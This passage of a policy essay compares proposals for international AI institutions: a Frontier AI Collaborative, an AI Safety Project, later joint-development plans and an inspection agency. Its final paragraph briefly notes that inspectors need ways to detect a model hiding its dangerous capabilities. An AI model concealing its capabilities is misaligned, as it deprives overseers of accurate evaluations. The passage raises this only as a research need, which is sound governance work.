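Howard was more accurate when he said that nobody could control the spread of AI models. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open and closed models on a cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The general gap is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

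Both figures come from test scores, which do not measure how useful a model is to a real attacker. They still suggest that the Collaborative could keep a flaw-finding model exclusive for perhaps half a year before anyone could download a similar one. The reward for joining a governance regime would then shrink to a few months' lead over excluded states. That lead could grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, but the Collaborative would have no power over that.

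A half-year lead over open-weight models is still valuable if defenders use it. The Collaborative could at first keep a new model in-house and distribute patches for the most widely used software, then give vetted teams in member countries access through an API. Once comparable open-weight models existed, it would have much less reason to withhold its own. Petropoulos and colleagues would tighten access as models become more capable, whereas this policy would loosen access as each model ages. The policy would require the Collaborative to have a frontier model at the start of the six months and to get another before they ended.

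## The AI Safety Project and later plans for joint AI development

A Collaborative that needed a new frontier model every few months would be expensive and hard to secure. The AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues propose in the same paper, would also need advanced models, but it would study them and publish what it learned. It would be a large laboratory with its own computing power and engineers, and it would get access to the leading AI companies' models through agreements with them. Its researchers would look for ways to test systems for reliability and dangerous capabilities, train them to behave better, and deploy them securely.

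Ho and colleagues describe AI safety as a public good, meaning everyone benefits from a result no matter who paid for it. Companies and governments may therefore spend too little on it unless they share the cost. A famous, well-equipped laboratory might also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

Because views of AI's dangers differ around the world, Ho and colleagues expect the Project to start with a few risk-conscious actors, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would have to broaden later so that developers everywhere recognised the results. Safety findings would be open to all. To encourage countries to join, the Project could give its members joint ownership of commercially valuable inventions, or cheap licences to use them.

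The summary table in the 2023 paper gives safety research a "No" for three of the four objectives and a "Maybe" for the fourth, ensuring safe development and use. Setting standards gets a "Yes" for that objective. One likely reason for the "Maybe" is that a better safety technique helps only if developers adopt it.

| | Frontier AI Collaborative | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI systems, and help in using them | Research on making AI reliable and hard to misuse |
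| Precedents | Gavi, the Global Fund, the nuclear fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority | CERN and ITER, an international fusion reactor project |
| Founders and members | Governments, development programmes and companies; possibly only states that have joined a governance regime | Risk-conscious governments, companies and civil society groups first; many countries later |
| Models needed | Models to distribute, bought or built | Companies' models to examine; older ones would do for some research |
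| How secrets could leak | Users imitate a model, or someone steals its weights | Researchers copy or imitate a company's model, or learn how to rebuild it |
| Safeguards | A clear mandate, limits on moving weights, exclusion of some states | Restricted membership, divided information, structured access, internal review |
| Main doubt | Whether it would beat other development aid, and whether it could avoid proliferation | Whether companies would grant access, and whether experts would do more good inside them |

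Leaks should be easier to contain at the Safety Project, which could vet each of its researchers. The Collaborative would have to serve many users it knows much less well.

Ho and colleagues compare only the Safety Project to CERN and ITER, but they cite Hogarth's plan for a CERN-like AI project as a forerunner of the Collaborative. People now use "CERN for AI" for both kinds of body. The London research institute Chatham House used it in a 2024 essay about an organisation for safety research, while Petropoulos and colleagues use it for an institution that builds trustworthy AI systems itself.

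### Objections to the Safety Project

The Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI. Ho and colleagues accept that these researchers may do their best work close to development, where they can see how systems are built, and that companies need their own safety experts. They suggest that company researchers could hold a second post at the Project or advise it. They also think the problem may shrink if safety work becomes a separate profession with its own institutions.

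Second posts would also make the laboratory easier for large technology companies to capture, because their employees would be part of its staff. Chatham House worries that such companies could capture a CERN for AI, and points to CERN's council, where each member state has one vote, as a possible protection. But CERN is purely intergovernmental, and Ho and colleagues want companies and civil society groups to take part in the Safety Project. They don't say how votes would be divided.

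Companies may also refuse to grant access, because a researcher who can examine a model closely might copy it or learn enough about its design and training to help a competitor rebuild it. Ho and colleagues reply that the access needed depends on the research. Researchers can use an API to develop tests of a model's capabilities and to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires the weights, but it may not require the latest model.

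This reply has become stronger since 2023, because interpretability researchers can now download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier without asking a company for access. They still need a company's consent to examine its newest closed model. Chatham House noted that leading companies had voluntarily promised such access, but questioned how much the promises would mean without legal requirements.

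*International AI Institutions* summarises a further objection, from Kaushik and Korda, to the idea of one large project. They doubt that a government could greatly speed up work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with something like the Manhattan Project. That project had a single goal, whereas in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what the goal is and how to reach it.

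Ho and colleagues do not address this objection, though they cite a call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" as a forerunner of their proposal. It seems less damaging to a laboratory modelled on CERN, whose main job is to provide equipment that no single country could afford, because researchers who disagree about alignment can still share a data centre. But someone has to decide whose experiments run first. Ho and colleagues want leaders who will direct the work to the most critical questions, which becomes harder the less researchers agree on what those questions are.

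### What government institutes already do

In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce might grow into a multilateral effort on safety research. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, and other governments set up similar bodies. In November 2024 ten such bodies met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its mission statement (2024). The members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission.

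The network has since narrowed its focus. At the end of 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice in testing AI, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

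API access is often enough for testing, but testing is only part of what the Safety Project would do. The network links national institutes but does not provide a joint laboratory where researchers from many countries could try out new ways of training models. The case for the Safety Project is therefore narrower than it was in 2023. It could pool computing power for experiments that are too expensive for any one institute and that companies have little reason to share.

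### Could a Collaborative do the safety research too?

Ho and colleagues suggest that a Collaborative could become a leading Safety Project. If the Collaborative trained its own models, its safety researchers could examine the weights, training data and failed experiments without negotiating with a company. They would also work next to the people building the systems, which would address the concern about separating safety research from development.

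These advantages depend on the Collaborative developing its own AI. With API access alone, its researchers would see no more than any other customer. Licensed weights would allow interpretability research, but the company that made the model might still keep its training methods secret.

Frontier development is also far more expensive than research on models built by others. VijayRaghavan and co-authors project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The Safety Project would need a lot of computing power, but it wouldn't have to pay for such runs. A merged body would also have to guard frontier weights, and its members would expect to use the models, so it would take on all the proliferation risks of a Collaborative.

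The merged body might find it harder to study other developers' models, because a company that hesitates to open its models to a neutral laboratory has more reason to refuse a competitor. Most people would still use the companies' models, so the body could know its own systems well but learn little about the ones that matter most. It would also have to judge the safety of models it had paid billions to build.

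Merging the two therefore makes sense mainly if governments have already decided to build frontier AI together. If they only want more safety research, combining the Safety Project with the Commission on Frontier AI would be cheaper. Ho and colleagues call that match "obvious". The Project's researchers could help the Commission assess the evidence on AI's risks, and neither body would need to distribute a model.

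### How others have responded

There appear to be few direct responses to the two proposals. *International AI Institutions*, published later in 2023, classifies the Safety Project under international joint research and the Collaborative under the distribution of benefits and access. The Collaborative is therefore listed separately from joint research plans that it partly resembles. In one of these, Kemp and co-authors propose a UN organisation that would build AI in the public interest and help meet international targets, which is close to what a Collaborative that developed its own systems would do.

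The review's criticisms of the two bodies mostly repeat the doubts of Ho and colleagues, but it adds a warning about participation, based on work by Veale and co-authors. They argue that many "AI for Good" projects invite people from poorer countries to take part without giving them the resources or institutional changes they would need to have any influence. The Collaborative could easily have the same problem if donors and companies made the decisions and only consulted recipients about their needs.

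Several later plans, which were not responses to the 2023 paper, also address whether countries should build advanced AI together. They are generally more ambitious, and they give more detail about who would be in charge.

### Brundage's single project

In late 2024, after leaving OpenAI, the 2023 co-author Miles Brundage proposed in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually combine their frontier work in one civilian project. It would proceed in four overlapping steps:

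1. Design and build chips and data centres secure enough to withstand the most capable government hackers.
2. Pool safety research, and agree on how much risk is acceptable as models improve.
3. Combine computing power, staff and technical secrets to build AI far beyond human ability.
4. Distribute the benefits around the world.

Brundage wants the United States to lead, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and from countries important to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the question of China's involvement needs to be addressed soon, and hopes that every country will eventually join. Companies could begin with small commitments so that none has to take a large risk at once. For example, one might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent.

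People everywhere could use the best model remotely, perhaps with a usage limit, and weaker versions more freely. The project might also place weaker models in secure data centres abroad or publish their weights. The plan's second step thus resembles the AI Safety Project proposed in 2023, and its last two steps resemble the Frontier AI Collaborative.

Brundage argues that a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when safety required it. This is an advantage over a Collaborative that was one developer among many. But the project would have to get far ahead first, and the developers of the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies. Unless most of those developers joined, a long pause would use up the lead.

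The project would also put an enormous amount of power in one place. Brundage acknowledges this and wants control to be spread much more widely than the technology. The most important decisions would need approval from many parties, and randomly selected members of the public might make some of them. He leaves open how companies would profit from what they built together.

### Belfield's allied partnership

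Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, released publicly in 2025) cites the 2023 paper as part of the recent debate and discusses a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for this partnership. CERN and ITER could include rival states because their research had no significant dual-use implications, whereas frontier AI has major military uses. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

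He prefers to compare the AI partnership to the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States leads that programme, a private company is the main contractor, and allies are in tiers that determine how much technology they receive and when. In the AI partnership, the US government would probably make the final decisions and have first access to the models, and the computing clusters would be in the United States. Allies could object or withdraw. They would also have some bargaining power, because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

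Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. He places the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Like the Collaborative, the partnership would be a public-private body that develops frontier AI, but it would do little to serve the 2023 paper's purposes. Poor countries would not be members. The partnership also could not be the "neutral coalition" that Ho and colleagues hoped would make an AI race less dangerous, because it would represent one side in that race. Even the allies would not be guaranteed access. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and it would still have the power to do so in Belfield's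 partnership.

### Middle-sized economies on their own

The plan that VijayRaghavan and 28 co-authors published in November 2025 starts from that problem. One of the co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The plan is for "AI bridge powers", middle-sized economies that have talent and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. If these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off, exploit their data or raise the price. If they limit their use of it, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

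VijayRaghavan and co-authors want bridge powers to build frontier models together, with a few core facilities and computing power spread across several countries. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access, and other countries might join as research partners. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, publish them, or combine these options. The plan assumes licensing for illustration.

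Of the three plans, this partnership is the closest to a Collaborative that develops its own AI. The main difference is that the Collaborative is partly for societies that could never afford frontier AI, whereas the partnership would protect the independence and industries of fairly rich countries. The partnership proposal does suggest that a group of states with differing interests would find it harder to withhold technology than a single state would.

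The evidence that bridge powers could reach the frontier is mixed. VijayRaghavan and co-authors report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in California, and it gives little indication of how many would return. The plan also assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

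VijayRaghavan and co-authors argue against simply using open-weight models, partly because they expect security agencies to press for an end to such releases once the models become dangerous enough. That would widen the gap between open and closed models. By December 2026 this had not happened, and the gap was still small. A country that depends on Chinese developers to keep releasing open-weight models is taking a risk, but it has lost little so far.

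Seven European countries have launched a smaller venture of this kind, the European Future AI Lab, a non-profit that will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the planned start in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The private money comes to €160 million a year, while VijayRaghavan and co-authors expect a single leading training run to cost $2.8 billion in 2027. To compete at the frontier, the lab will need much cheaper methods or much more money.

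### An inspection agency instead

Some advocates of a binding AI treaty think all such plans distract governments from the more urgent task of enforcing limits on AI development. They want governments first to agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then to create an agency like the IAEA to check that developers respect them. They argue that the versions of a CERN for AI that governments might actually fund would create one more laboratory, some way behind the leaders, and do little for safety. A version that merged the leading companies and paused all other frontier work might do a lot for safety, but they think the companies and their governments are very unlikely to agree to it.

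This approach has some political support. In September 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

Belfield proposes both an inspection agency and a joint project, which the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* grant summary describes as "two reinforcing institutions". In Belfield's fuller plan, only countries that accepted the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, and the agency would also promote research and share benefits. States that could gain chips or models would have more reason to admit inspectors, much as access to the Collaborative's technology might reward states for joining a governance regime.

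This shows that the institutions are compatible, but governments have limited money and attention, and they can set up a laboratory without ever agreeing to inspections. The reply is stronger for the Safety Project than for another frontier developer. Inspectors need reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to tell when a model might be hiding them. A safety laboratory could supply that expertise without training a frontier model of its own. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee wanted similar expertise for its Authority.
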